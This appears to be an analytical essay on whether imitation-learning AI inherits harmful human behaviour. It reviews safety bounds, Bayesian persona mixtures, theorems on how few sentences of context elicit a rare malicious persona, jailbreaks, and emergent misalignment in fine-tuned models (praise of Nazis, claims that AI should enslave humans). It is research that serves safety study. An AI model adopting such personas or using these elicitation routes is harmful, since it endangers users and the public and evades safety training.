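# Whether the worst human behavior is already catastrophic when an AI imitates it

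## The claim that imitating humans is safe, and the objection from the worst humans

Imitation learning trains an AI system on records of what people have done. Given a situation, the system predicts what a person would do and does that. In reinforcement learning, the main alternative, the system tries actions and receives scores, and training makes the high-scoring actions more likely. An imitation learner (or imitator) is trained to resemble its demonstrators, the people whose behavior or writing it learns from, rather than to raise a score.

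Some researchers argue that imitating humans is safe because humans have not wiped out humanity, so a machine that does only what humans do should not wipe it out either. The obvious objection is that humans include swindlers, terrorists and would-be dictators, and a system that learned from everybody learned from them too. If a user can make a thousand copies of such a system act like one of them at once, it is little assurance that the system is no worse than a person.

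### How one model imitates millions of people

The closest existing thing to a pure imitator is a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. The model receives the opening of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token the author actually wrote becomes slightly more probable. After enough training, the model can write by repeatedly drawing a token from its own probabilities and adding it to the text.

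A language model's demonstrators are the many people who wrote its training text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) describes small experimental models trained on 500 billion tokens from about 500 million documents. Commercial developers use far more. An automatic classifier rated 5.5% of the paper's tokens harmful. The classifier rated documents, so this figure does not give the share of dangerous authors.

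Many different people wrote the text in a corpus like this. A sermon and a ransom note call for different next words, and a model that predicts both well has to pick up what sort of person is writing. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) starts from the point that a model must model the many kinds of speakers who produce the text in order to predict it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a base model at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In a story that the model completed, Linda asks her former colleague David for a job reference, and David, who secretly wants the same job, writes a lukewarm one. Producing that story takes some representation of what each of them wants and believes, and some familiarity with petty betrayal, which is common in human writing.

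Researchers call such a character a persona. Minder and colleagues define it as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends and still have one persona, because their values stay the same and the situation explains the change in tone.

A mixture is a convenient description of all this. It treats the model's behavior as a weighted sum of the behaviors of different kinds of people:

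P(y | x) = Σₖ wₖ(x) · Pₖ(y | x)

Here x is the context, y is the continuation, Pₖ is the behavior of people of kind k, and wₖ(x) is their share of the mixture once the model has the context. Before any context, their share is their weight, wₖ. Conditioning means giving the model a context, which changes the shares by Bayes' rule: wₖ(x) is proportional to wₖ times the probability that people of kind k would have written x. Suppose Victorian naturalists have a weight of 1 in 1,000, and an opening sentence is 1,000 times as likely to come from one of them as from anybody else. After that sentence, their share is about one half. This is why a kind of person can be rare in the data but common in the output, though the formula doesn't imply that the network represents each kind separately.

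### Why assistant models are only partly evidence

Claude, ChatGPT and similar products are assistant models. Developers train a base model further on dialogues, usually with rewards for the answers they prefer, until it reliably produces one persona, the helpful Assistant. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learners penalized for straying from a purely predictive base model. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, a nonprofit that designs alternatives to such systems, describes the same two stages and argues that each can introduce unwanted goals, because imitation can copy human drives and rewards can encourage the pursuit of approval.

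So today's leading systems are not pure imitators. How much they still imitate is unclear, and Marks and colleagues report evidence on both sides. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a bare request for a poem about cats, without the usual chat formatting, it treated the line as part of a code notebook and continued with the notebook's metadata, as a base model would. In another test, a user's message asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to solve a dice problem if a coin landed heads and to write a program for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The model then had to finish the user's sentence about how the coin fell. It wrote heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it kept favoring whichever outcome led to the harmless task, while its base model stayed near 50%.

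A pure predictor has no preference about how a coin toss turns out. The result is stronger evidence because it appeared on the user's side of the dialogue, and standard post-training (the stage that turns a base model into an assistant) adjusts only the Assistant's side, as *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* points out. Evidence from assistant models therefore applies only partly to imitators, and it can make them look safer or more dangerous than they are. An assistant's refusal to play a villain may come entirely from the later training, and its misconduct may come from the rewards rather than from imitating people.

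### The simple argument

The best-known case for the safety of imitators is by Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, which appeared in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, open with what they call a simple argument. It has two premises:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, to the point of making everyone defenseless.
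2. Very few humans who had such control would accept human extinction.

An imitator that took control of humanity and then caused or allowed its extinction would be acting unlike a human in both respects, and anyone could tell it apart from a person. This outcome is very unlikely with an advanced imitator, because an advanced imitator is one that is hard to tell apart from a person. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the burden of proof is on anyone who predicts extinction from an imitator, and that they must carefully defend every step of their argument.

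The argument that imitating humans is safe relies on a human-level ceiling, the claim that an imitator's abilities and conduct stay within what its demonstrators do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves a related formal result, an upper bound on the probability that an imitator causes an event that would have been unlikely under its demonstrator.

Most of the 2025 paper rebuts six arguments for the opposite conclusion, and these arguments typically concern an *inhuman* danger. One, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that good prediction requires decisions about where to direct attention, that whatever makes those decisions has accurate prediction as its goal, and that the surest way to reach almost any goal is to seize control of the world's resources first. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a subroutine has only ever had effects inside its own computation,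 so the simplest model of its own actions contains no outside world to seize. This exchange is about a failure of imitation, whereas the objection from the worst humans supposes that the imitation succeeds.

One of the six does come close to it. In a story by the writer Gwern Branwen, an imitator mistakes its own past output for the origin story of a superintelligent AI, and continues the story to its bad end. Cohen and Hutter think this unlikely to happen by default, but grant that someone could arrange it, as with ChaosGPT, a program whose anonymous creator told a language model to play a world-destroying AI. They reply that the imitator is copying a human author, and no human author knows how to take over the world, so the villain's plan would work only within the story.

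That reply works well for superintelligences, because nobody has ever been one, but it is much weaker for con artists. If an AI reproduces a begging letter that once worked on its recipient, the copy can work too.

The simple argument is only about extinction; Cohen and Hutter do not claim that an imitator would never defraud anyone or help to kill a thousand people. Its premise about total control ("no human has ever") allows no exceptions, but the "very few" premise allows some, and a faithful copy of one of those exceptions would be a good imitation. For such people, the argument rests entirely on the premise about total control. In an online discussion of the paper, Matthew Barnett attributed humans' failure to gain such control to a lack of ability, not of desire.

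### Miller's objection and Grilo's replies

That discussion began on April 30, 2024, when Grilo (2024) posted the draft, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, well before the journal published the paper. On May 2 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller called the argument "extremely naive." Miller wrote that an imitator could easily become an extinction risk if the people it imitates want all or a large part of humanity dead, and that many people do. Miller's examples were radical environmentalists who call for a much smaller population, jihadists who call for death to unbelievers, racists who want other races gone, and certain philosophical pessimists. Miller conceded that the pessimists usually take care not to recommend genocide, but thought it a logical outgrowth of their views. Miller feared an approach to safety that assumes the whole world shares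 the values of "Bay Area liberals."

Grilo answered the next day, with several replies of uneven quality.

Grilo argued that groups like these will not train the most powerful models. Google's Gemini had cost $630 million by Grilo's figure, and by the time a terrorist group could afford something equally capable, the leading models would be far ahead. This is probably true, and it would be a sufficient answer if the danger were an imitator trained on terrorists alone. But a group that cannot afford to train a model can still use one, and a model trained on everyone's writing has already learned from whatever the terrorists wrote.

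Grilo added that the leading models imitate most humans, and most humans do not want to cause extinction. This is fair as a claim about averages, but we can infer little from it about what a model does after a context that only an extremist would have written, because conditioning is meant to move the model away from the average.

The strongest reply to Miller distinguishes calling for extinction from being willing to cause it. Grilo wrote that most people who argue for a smaller population would not kill anyone even if they faced no consequences. Grilo gave no data, but the claim is plausible, and it has an implication for imitators that neither Grilo nor Miller drew. Extremists' writing is largely advocacy, so a faithful imitation of someone who rants about mass death would mostly rant about it too, rather than try to cause it.

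On the jihadists, Grilo observed that six billion deaths would be terrible but quite far from extinction, since the world had only two billion people in 1927. Grilo is right, but also concedes nearly everything to a reader worried about catastrophes short of extinction. Grilo also suggested that the risk depends on the balance between offense and defense, and therefore on the share of the world's resources that terrorists control, and that historical trends point to a shrinking share. Whether this helps depends on how many more resources defense takes than attack, which the exchange did not settle.

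### Three outcomes and two routes

Distinguishing between the outcomes resolves much of the disagreement. Serious ordinary harm is what criminals do now, such as fraud, blackmail, a murder, or a bombing. Catastrophe means mass death or the lasting seizure of a state. Extinction means that no humans are left. Permanent loss of human control is a separate outcome of similar severity.

Cohen and Hutter have a stronger argument than Miller about extinction. No demonstrator has caused it, and wanting to cause it is not evidence of knowing how. There is little to dispute about serious ordinary harm, since people commit it every day and an accurate imitator of those people would too. Both sides can therefore be right, because they are mostly talking about different kinds of harm. The question of catastrophe short of extinction remains open. Neither premise of the simple argument rules it out, because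 a person can kill millions without having total control over humanity or wanting humanity to end.

The harm can also arrive by two routes. A harmful character may surface unasked, or someone may call it up on purpose.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model could act on a goal that nobody mentioned. Something in the context suggests a certain type of person, that type of person would have a certain goal, and the model generates words that enact it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) documents a related but much milder effect, in which Llama 3.3 70B, an assistant model from Meta, drifted away from its Assistant persona as a simulated user expressed emotional distress. Marks and colleagues nonetheless expect that dangerous AI behavior, if it comes, will have recognizably human sources such as ambition, paranoia, resentment or megalomania.

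ChaosGPT took the deliberate route, and so does anyone who writes a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training.

The rarity of a murderous persona protects far better against accidents than against deliberate misuse. If the persona appears unprompted in one run out of a billion, where a run is one use of a model on one task from start to finish, the expected harm is that rate times the number of runs times the harm each such run causes. A small enough weight in the mixture of personas can keep that total low. But a user who wants the persona can write a context that makes it likely. Useful protections against that user include control over who has access, safety training that holds up, and the possibility that the persona is not very good at murder. Grilo's point about what most humans want therefore answers the worry about accidents well, but not the worry about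 deliberate misuse.

### The steps the objection needs

Bengio and colleagues state the worry more fully than Miller's short comment does. They argue that humans are agents and are not always benign, so a model trained on their text should learn malicious behavior along with grammar and reasoning. The prompt evokes a persona, which may be a very specific type of person. In that persona, the model can do things that no person can, since it may run as millions of instances that exchange information much faster than people talk.

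Michael Cohen is an author of both this paper and the simple argument. The two conflict less than they seem to, because the simple argument is about faithful imitators and extinction, while Bengio and colleagues are worried about a wider class of dangers, including imitators that exceed human-level ability by using tools and working in large numbers.

Put in order, the objection needs four things to be true:

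1. The behavior is in the model. The training text must contain enough of what such people do, as opposed to what they proclaim or what others write about them, for the model to have learned it.
2. Someone or something can call it up. A context has to raise the persona's share of the mixture from a tiny weight to a dominant one, and keep it there for as long as the task takes.
3. The copy is good enough. Its lies have to convince people, and its plans have to survive the first obstacle.
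4. Copies do more harm than the original person could. Otherwise each one is a single additional offender in a world that already has many.

Serious ordinary harm does not require the cooperation of many other people. Catastrophe nearly always does, because very few fraudsters or terrorists come close to causing one alone. The rulers who caused catastrophes had armies and obedient officials, which a model does not gain by reproducing a dictator's speech.

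The requirements also conflict. The people whose conduct would be worst to copy are few, and the competent ones had good reason not to write down how they worked.

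## What a rare harmful demonstrator does to a safety bound

A perfect imitator of a mixed population does harm as often as that population does. Suppose that for the length of one run the imitator behaves like a person drawn at random. The probability of some bad event B is then

P(B) = Σₖ wₖ · Pₖ(B)

where wₖ is the weight of people of kind k, and Pₖ(B) is the probability that such a person, in the same position, would bring the event about. If one person in a million is a thief who would empty a stranger's bank account half the time, given the chance, then the imitator empties it in one run out of two million.

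A perfect imitator is therefore no worse than the average of its demonstrators, which is reassuring when offenders are rare. But this guarantee holds only while the demonstrators' shares stay at their starting values. The guarantee that holds in every context is that the imitator is no worse than the worst single demonstrator, because a weighted average never exceeds its largest term. This is much weaker, and in this example it allows theft half the time.

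Context changes the shares, but it does not raise the overall risk as long as the population supplies the context. A few openings make an offender likely, and the rest make one slightly less likely than before. Averaged over all the openings that members of the population would write, in the proportions in which they would write them, the shares equal the original weights. This average no longer guarantees that context won't raise the risk when somebody picks the opening on purpose.

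The risk also depends on how long the system imitates one person before switching to another. One author usually writes a whole document, so a system trained on documents that starts imitating an offender continues until the document ends. A developer could instead collect demonstrations from a large pool of workers, with a new worker for every step. Suppose a crime takes three steps, and only one demonstrator in a million would take any of them. The system that imitates whole documents commits the crime with a probability of at most 10⁻⁶, while the system that imitates the pool does so with a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁸, because it would have to draw an offender three times in a row.

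### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

All this assumes perfect copying. A real imitator learns from limited data, and its errors could make it worse than anyone it learned from. The formal result by Cohen and Hutter with Neel Nanda addresses this problem. Their imitator keeps learning while it acts and can have the demonstrator choose an action in its place.

The imitator starts with a list of possible models of how the demonstrator chooses actions, each with a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the models that assigned that action a high probability. At each step the imitator considers only the plausible models. A model is plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all models with greater weight, where α is a caution parameter between 0 and 1. A lower α includes more models and makes the imitator more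 careful.

For each possible action, the imitator then takes the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. Suppose two models remain. One gives a 90% probability to approving a loan and 10% to refusing it, and the other gives 60% and 40%. The imitator approves with a probability of 60%, refuses with a probability of 10%, and asks the demonstrator for help with the remaining probability of 30%. The probability of asking shrinks as the models come to agree. The paper proves that the sum of the cubes of this probability at each step, over an infinite lifetime, has a finite expected value, so requests for help become rare, though they may never stop.

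The paper's toy example is a travel agent who chooses restaurant features for three clients, each of whom quits if the choices stop matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million candidate models and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 simulations of 32,768 steps each, no client quit, and the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, or on roughly 4% of the occasions when a client wanted a recommendation.

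### The bound in numbers

The safety result itself is Theorem 5, which the paper names "Preserving Unlikeliness." Let P be the probability that B happens within t steps if the demonstrator does all the acting. Let E be the event that the correct demonstrator model stays plausible throughout. Then

P(B and E, under the imitator) ≤ t²s / [log(t²s / 27P) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / 3P^(1/3))]³

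with s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/v + 12)

Here |A| is the number of available actions, and v is the prior weight of the correct demonstrator model (a different quantity from wₖ, the share of one kind of person in a population). All logarithms are natural.

The theorem's two main assumptions are that the correct model is on the list from the start and that the situation is "fair," meaning that the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. The result is useful only if α is also well below v. Cohen and Hutter concede that the first assumption is unrealistic in many settings, and they have no general advice on estimating v.

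An inequality in the proof shows that the bound drops below 1, and so becomes informative, only if P is smaller than about e^−(t²s)^(1/3). With two actions, a prior weight v of 0.1, a caution parameter of 0.01 and a single step, s is 2 × 1,000,000 × 252, or 504 million, and its cube root is about 796. The bound is therefore uninformative unless the demonstrator's own probability of the bad event is below roughly e⁻⁷⁹⁶, which is about 10⁻³⁴⁶. To bring the bound down to one in a thousand, that probability would have to be near e⁻⁷⁹⁶⁵.

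No population with even one real offender comes close to such figures. There are about eight billion people, so an act that exactly one of them would take has an average probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. The theorem gives no information about that act or one that a million people would take.

Better knowledge of the demonstrator barely helps. Even if the imitator starts out certain of the correct model (v = 1), the threshold is still e⁻⁴¹⁶. Adjusting the caution parameter α involves a trade-off. The theorem applies only when E holds, and E can fail with probability up to α/v, which is 10% in the example. That is far too high if B is a massacre. Setting α to 10⁻¹⁰ reduces that maximum to one in a billion, but it also lowers the threshold to about e to the power of minus 80 billion.

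The bound is crude, so it does not show that the imitator is dangerous, and the paper leaves open whether its dependence on α can be improved. One line of the proof gives a far tighter bound for a single step. As long as E holds, the probability that the imitator takes any given action is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's own probability of taking it, where θ is the probability of asking for help. Since θ cannot exceed 1, a single step at most doubles the risk. If offenders with a weight of 10⁻⁹ would certainly act and nobody else would, the imitator acts with a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁹. This guarantee is useful, but it weakens over many steps because the factors multiply and because the proof can limit the amount of asking only on average. A very unlikely event might coincide with an unusually long spell of asking.

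In both versions, a careful imitator adds little to the harm its demonstrators would do, at least over a few steps. But both start from P, so if P includes a tail of real offenders, even perfect copying won't bring the guarantee below what that tail contributes.

### Whether caution removes the offenders

Under the minimum rule, the imitator never chooses to steal if even one plausible model gives theft a probability of zero. Whether such a model exists depends on what the models describe.

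Suppose each model describes one person, and the imitator is unsure which person it is learning from. The plausible candidates are an honest person who always declines to steal and a thief who steals half the time. The imitator takes each action with the lower of the two candidates' probabilities, so it never steals, because the honest person never does. It declines 50% of the time and asks for help the other 50%.

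However, the veto applies to every action that some plausible person would never take, including generous and imaginative ones, so an imitator with a varied list of people would constantly ask for help. The help also comes from the demonstrator, who may be the thief. In that case, the imitator asks for help half the time, the thief steals on half of those occasions, and a theft takes place 25% of the time. The first theft also proves that the demonstrator is not the honest person, so the imitator copies the thief from then on.

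Now suppose the demonstrator is the population as a whole, a single varied source that steals once in a million opportunities. The correct model gives theft a probability of 10⁻⁶, and with enough data every other plausible model gives it nearly the same probability, so the lowest of their estimates is also close to 10⁻⁶. Another theorem in the paper shows that, as long as E holds, the imitator's choices converge to the demonstrator's, which include the thefts.

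The rule may delay thefts for a long time. Until somebody steals, a model in which nobody ever steals fits the data as well as the correct one does. While that model remains plausible, a theft requires the imitator to ask for help and the demonstrator to respond by stealing. If these are the only two models on the list, the imitator asks with a probability of one in a million and the demonstrator steals with the same probability, so theft happens about once in a trillion steps. This delay benefits an imitator that starts out knowing nothing, but not a language model, because its training text is full of crimes and has ruled out the hypothesis that nobody commits them before the first run.

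A base model copies a varied source of this kind.

In their paper on reinforcement learners held close to a base model, Cohen and colleagues assume that the early actions come from a trusted source, such as randomly sampled humans. They say these humans need to be trusted only to avoid the particular bad outcomes in question. In their conclusion, they hope that a good approximation of the cautious imitator could keep even a superhuman planner from doing some bad thing X, provided that "the demonstrator(s) never attempt to do X."

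We have to check that condition separately for each X. If X is seizing total control and exterminating humanity, the condition is plausible for almost any group of people, which fits the simple argument about extinction. If X is fraud, the condition fails for almost any large group. If X is mass murder, the answer depends on how many demonstrators there are and who picked them. A developer can vet a thousand contractors, but nobody has vetted the people who wrote the internet's text. As an illustration, if one person in a million would attempt mass murder, the chance that a random sample contains no such person is 99.9% for 1,000 people and 37% for one million. A hundred million authors would include about a hundred such people.

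Even blameless demonstrators would not be enough to make an ordinary Bayesian imitator, one without the minimum rule, safe. Cohen and colleagues show that in a situation unlike any in its data, such an imitator must assign some probability to actions its demonstrators would never take, especially simple ones, because it lacks the evidence to rule them out. A second system that pursues a reward while staying close to the imitator can exploit that probability.

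They found a mild case of this in practice. They trained an agent to play a teacher in conversations with a student, rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and capped its total departure from the base model Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats. (A nat is a unit of evidence, and n nats multiply the odds by eⁿ.) The agent learned to say nothing, because this tended to produce empty replies from the student, which earned a middling but reliable score. Ten nats are enough for the agent to routinely do something the base model would do about once in 22,000 times. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds with silence, so the base model seems to overestimate how often people do this.

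By the same arithmetic, making a persona of weight w certain takes log(1/w) nats. That is 13.8 nats for a weight of one in a million and 20.7 for one in a billion, so a persona that is a thousand times rarer takes only 50% more nats.

In theory, the cautious imitator would solve the problem of leftover probability. With high probability, a cap measured against it is at least as strict as a cap measured against the real demonstrator. But computing it exactly is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues describe how to approximate it in practice as an open question. The obvious candidate is an ensemble of ordinary models, but they are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible.

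### How context raises a small weight

A reward is one way to pay the price of rarity, and context is another. The earlier rule for how context changes the shares is easiest to use here in terms of odds. For a harmful kind of person with weight w, let P₋(x) be the probability that such a person would write the context x, and P₊(x) the probability that anyone else would. Their new share w(x) then follows from

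w(x) / (1 − w(x)) = w / (1 − w) × P₋(x) / P₊(x)

Context multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio. On a log scale, this multiplication becomes addition, so each sentence raises or lowers the log-odds by some number of nats.

Suppose each sentence adds 5 nats of evidence for a persona, which multiplies its odds by about 148. A persona that starts with a weight of one in a million then has a share of 0.015% after one sentence, 2% after two, 77% after three and 99.8% after four. A tester who tried only one-sentence contexts would almost never see the persona and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it was unreachable.

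Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) turned this reasoning into a theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behavior, such as politeness, and describe the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component with weight w and a well-behaved one. The theorem has two conditions. First, the ill-behaved component's average score must be at most some negative number γ in any context. Second, each additional sentence typical of the ill-behaved component must provide, on average, more than β nats of evidence for that component, however long the text already is.

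Under these conditions, for any small margin ε, there exists a text of

n = (1/β) · (log 1/w + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences after which the average score of the model's next sentence is below γ + ε. The derivation is short. To get within ε of the ill-behaved component's score, it is enough for the ratio P₊/P₋ to fall to wε/4. Every sentence multiplies the ratio by e^(−β) or less, and solving for the number of sentences gives the formula.

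With ε = 0.1, the formula gives these lengths in sentences:

| Weight w | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 17.5 | 8.8 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 24.4 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| 10⁻¹² | 31.3 | 15.7 | 6.3 | 1.6 |

At β = 5, eliciting a persona that is a thousand times rarer takes less than a sentence and a half of additional context. If the assumptions hold, rarity is a very weak defense against someone who controls the context, and β matters far more than w.

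Wolf and colleagues also analyze some common defenses. Protective text that the developer places before the user's raises the required length roughly in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for the well-behaved component, which the user has to outweigh. If the developer generates many answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the required length grows with the logarithm of the number of answers. Choosing the best of 100 adds less than one sentence at β = 5. Within the theory, none of these defenses makes the behavior unreachable.

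The guarantee covers only the next sentence, while a long fraud or an assassination plot needs the persona to last. The paper acknowledges this and suggests scoring whole paragraphs instead, which would change the values of w and β. A low behavior score also doesn't imply skill, since even an extremely vicious sentence can be useless to a criminal.

### How well real models fit the theory

Assuming that a language model is a mixture adds almost nothing by itself, because anyone can write a probability distribution over text as a weighted sum, for instance by grouping the training sources. The substantive claim is that a network adjusts each component's share roughly according to Bayes' rule as it reads a context. Several groups have tested this claim since 2023.

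In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) trained small models on an equal mix of sequences from five artificial sources, so they knew the sources should have equal starting weights. They then measured how the models' predictions improved with more examples from one source. A formula derived from Bayes' rule recovered roughly equal starting weights. When fitted to only the first 5% of each curve, it predicted the rest with an average error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best of three non-Bayesian formulas, but it did no better than the others when fitted to the whole curve. This is decent evidence that the formula's weights correspond to something real, though other researchers have proposed different mechanisms for learning from context, including one that resembles gradient descent.

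The same paper compared the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Safety training had reduced the prior probability of harmful behavior but had not made that behavior harder to learn from context. In the theorem's terms, the training lowered w, which matters only through its logarithm. This result does not always hold, however. In the small models, enough extra training on one source also eroded what they knew about the others, though larger models needed more training before this happened.

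More direct evidence comes from inside the network. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open language models data from 40 hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between unseen states and emit symbols. An ideal Bayesian observer would keep a running probability for each unseen state. The researchers could read those probabilities off the language models' internal activity with a linear formula, and the fit (R²) peaked at between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and the process. Interventions on that part of the activity preserved the quality of the predictions, while control interventions damaged it badly. *Stories in Space* (2026) proposes that reading a story is a similar movement through a space of beliefs, but the processes tested here were toys, and "this author is a con man"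 is a much richer hypothesis than the state of a Markov model.

The closest test to the case at hand is by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked assistant models yes-or-no questions about personas such as a psychopath or a narcissist, and measured how the answers changed as the context supplied more examples of the persona's answers. They also pushed the models' internal activity toward or away from the persona, a technique known as steering. Their formula for the log odds of the persona is

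log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

where N is the number of examples, m is the strength of the steering, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data (γ and α have new meanings here). The constant b does the work of the starting weight. Steering acts as if it changed that weight, and context adds evidence.

The formula predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98, and the models switched abruptly from one persona to the other, as Bayes' rule implies. I would not read too much into the 0.98, because it describes averages over 100 contexts. The researchers also held out steering strengths rather than personas, so the formula had already been fitted to the same persona at other strengths. And agreeing with a psychopath's opinions on a questionnaire is very different from acting like one.

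The study also bears on the assumption that β is constant, because the exponent 1 − α is below 1, so each further example adds less evidence than the one before. Wolf and colleagues prove that their conclusion still holds if the evidence per sentence does not fade too quickly, but the required texts become longer. If, for example, the total evidence grows with the square root of the length and the first sentence provides 5 nats, the lengths at β = 5 rise from 3.5 and 4.9 sentences to about 12 and 24, which is still short.

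A bigger problem is that the published values come from behaviors that are easy to tell apart. For behaviors such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration in Llama models, Wolf and colleagues report β between 5 and 20 and log(1/w) between 18 and 30, which corresponds to weights between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹³. Nobody knows how to extract the components of a real model, so they used copies of the model fine-tuned to display the behavior as stand-ins. Disagreeableness shows in every sentence, but a competent fraudster writes like an honest salesman until the money is transferred. For most of the fraudster's text, β is therefore close to zero, and the formula gives either a very long context or no value at all.

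For the base version of Llama 2 13B, which is a pure imitator, the paper estimates β at only 1 to 2, which would mean roughly 9 to 18 sentences for a persona with a weight of one in a million. Yet the base model began to give bad answers after a single sentence, when the assistant version's answers were still all good. This is probably because the bad behavior has a much higher starting weight in the base model. The paper conjectures that safety training both lowers w and raises β, so that bad behavior becomes rarer but each sentence does more to bring it back.

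The theorem also needs w to be above zero. This always holds in a trivial sense, because a language model gives some probability to every string of text, but that does not mean the model has a component that can plan a bombing. Context can select only among components that training has put there. Bigelow and colleagues make a similar remark about steering, that if a model does not represent a concept at all, no amount of steering will change its belief in it.

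Finally, the risk depends on whose words count as evidence about the demonstrator. The imitator that Cohen and Hutter designed with Nanda updates its weights only on actions that the demonstrator chose. What other people write to it is an observation, and gives no evidence of who the demonstrator is. If a user offers it a bribe, the corrupt members of the population respond to the bribe, but their weight is as small as before, so the average still limits the risk. A base model processes the whole context as one document, so a user can write the offender's lines, and the model treats them as evidence about who is writing. Chat formats, which mark the user's words, partly restore the separation between observations and the demonstrator's actions, but only as far as the model has been trained to use the marks.

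## Evidence that harmful characters can be called up in language models

Researchers discovered by accident that a little extra training can bring out a malicious character in a polite assistant model. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first published the experiment in February 2025 and revisit it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They gave OpenAI's assistant model GPT-4o a short further round of training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 programming requests with answers. Every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw.

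Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, and it then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. Its answers to harmless questions unrelated to programming also began to include praise for Nazi ideology, recommendations of violence and claims that AI should enslave humans. The test used eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and a second model scored the answers for harm. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of harmful examples.

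Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself. A programmer who writes flawed code on request is being helpful, but one who adds flaws without telling the user is careless or malicious.

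They also compared the insecure-code models with models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. The models trained not to refuse did as users asked but did not become broadly malicious, while the insecure-code models usually still refused explicit requests for harm. Someone planning a poisoning would therefore get more help from a model trained not to refuse than from an insecure-code model. This makes emergent misalignment better evidence about harmful characters that appear without being asked for than about deliberate misuse.

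The effect does not depend on safety training, since Betley and colleagues also found it in a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. After the same fine-tuning, the base model answered every question with code, so they put the questions inside a small web application. The base model then gave misaligned answers more often than the assistant version did. The researchers advise caution about the exact rates, because a line of code that pops up the message "join my cult" is both insecure code and a misaligned answer.

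### The persona account

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already learned from text. Some of the people and fictional characters in the training text would hand over flawed code without mentioning the flaws. Fine-tuning a model to produce such code may work by making it more likely to imitate those characters, which would also bring out their other behavior.

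Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts. They built one with 2.1 million features from the model's activity on text like its original training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects, picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and steered the model toward each one to see how its answers changed.

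The feature with the strongest effect was normally most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The feature was also very active on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character, so fine-tuning and jailbreaking seem to work partly through the same feature.

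A second experiment supports the idea that the character was there beforehand. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, with a grader that gave higher scores to worse answers. It became broadly misaligned too. Examples of bad advice might teach a model how a malicious person talks, but scores contain almost no such information. In a version without safety training, the written reasoning sometimes included references to a "bad boy persona" or to characters from well-known jailbreaks.

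The toxic persona feature also became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while misaligned answers didn't appear until 25% were bad for health advice and 75% for code. A developer who tested only the answers could miss the early change.

It is less clear that this character resembles a dangerous person, because much of what the fine-tuning strengthened seems theatrical. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and many of the other influential features related to sarcasm, satire or fan fiction.

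The change also seemed easy to undo, since about 120 examples of secure code brought the misaligned GPT-4o's rate down to 0.1%. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts some doubt on how general such recoveries are. Its misaligned models also appeared to recover after a few good examples, but differences in answer length explained most of the recovery. With the lengths evened out, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

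### Tracing the villains to web pages

If the characters come from the original training text, researchers should be able to find what kind of text they come from. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, using four open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect.

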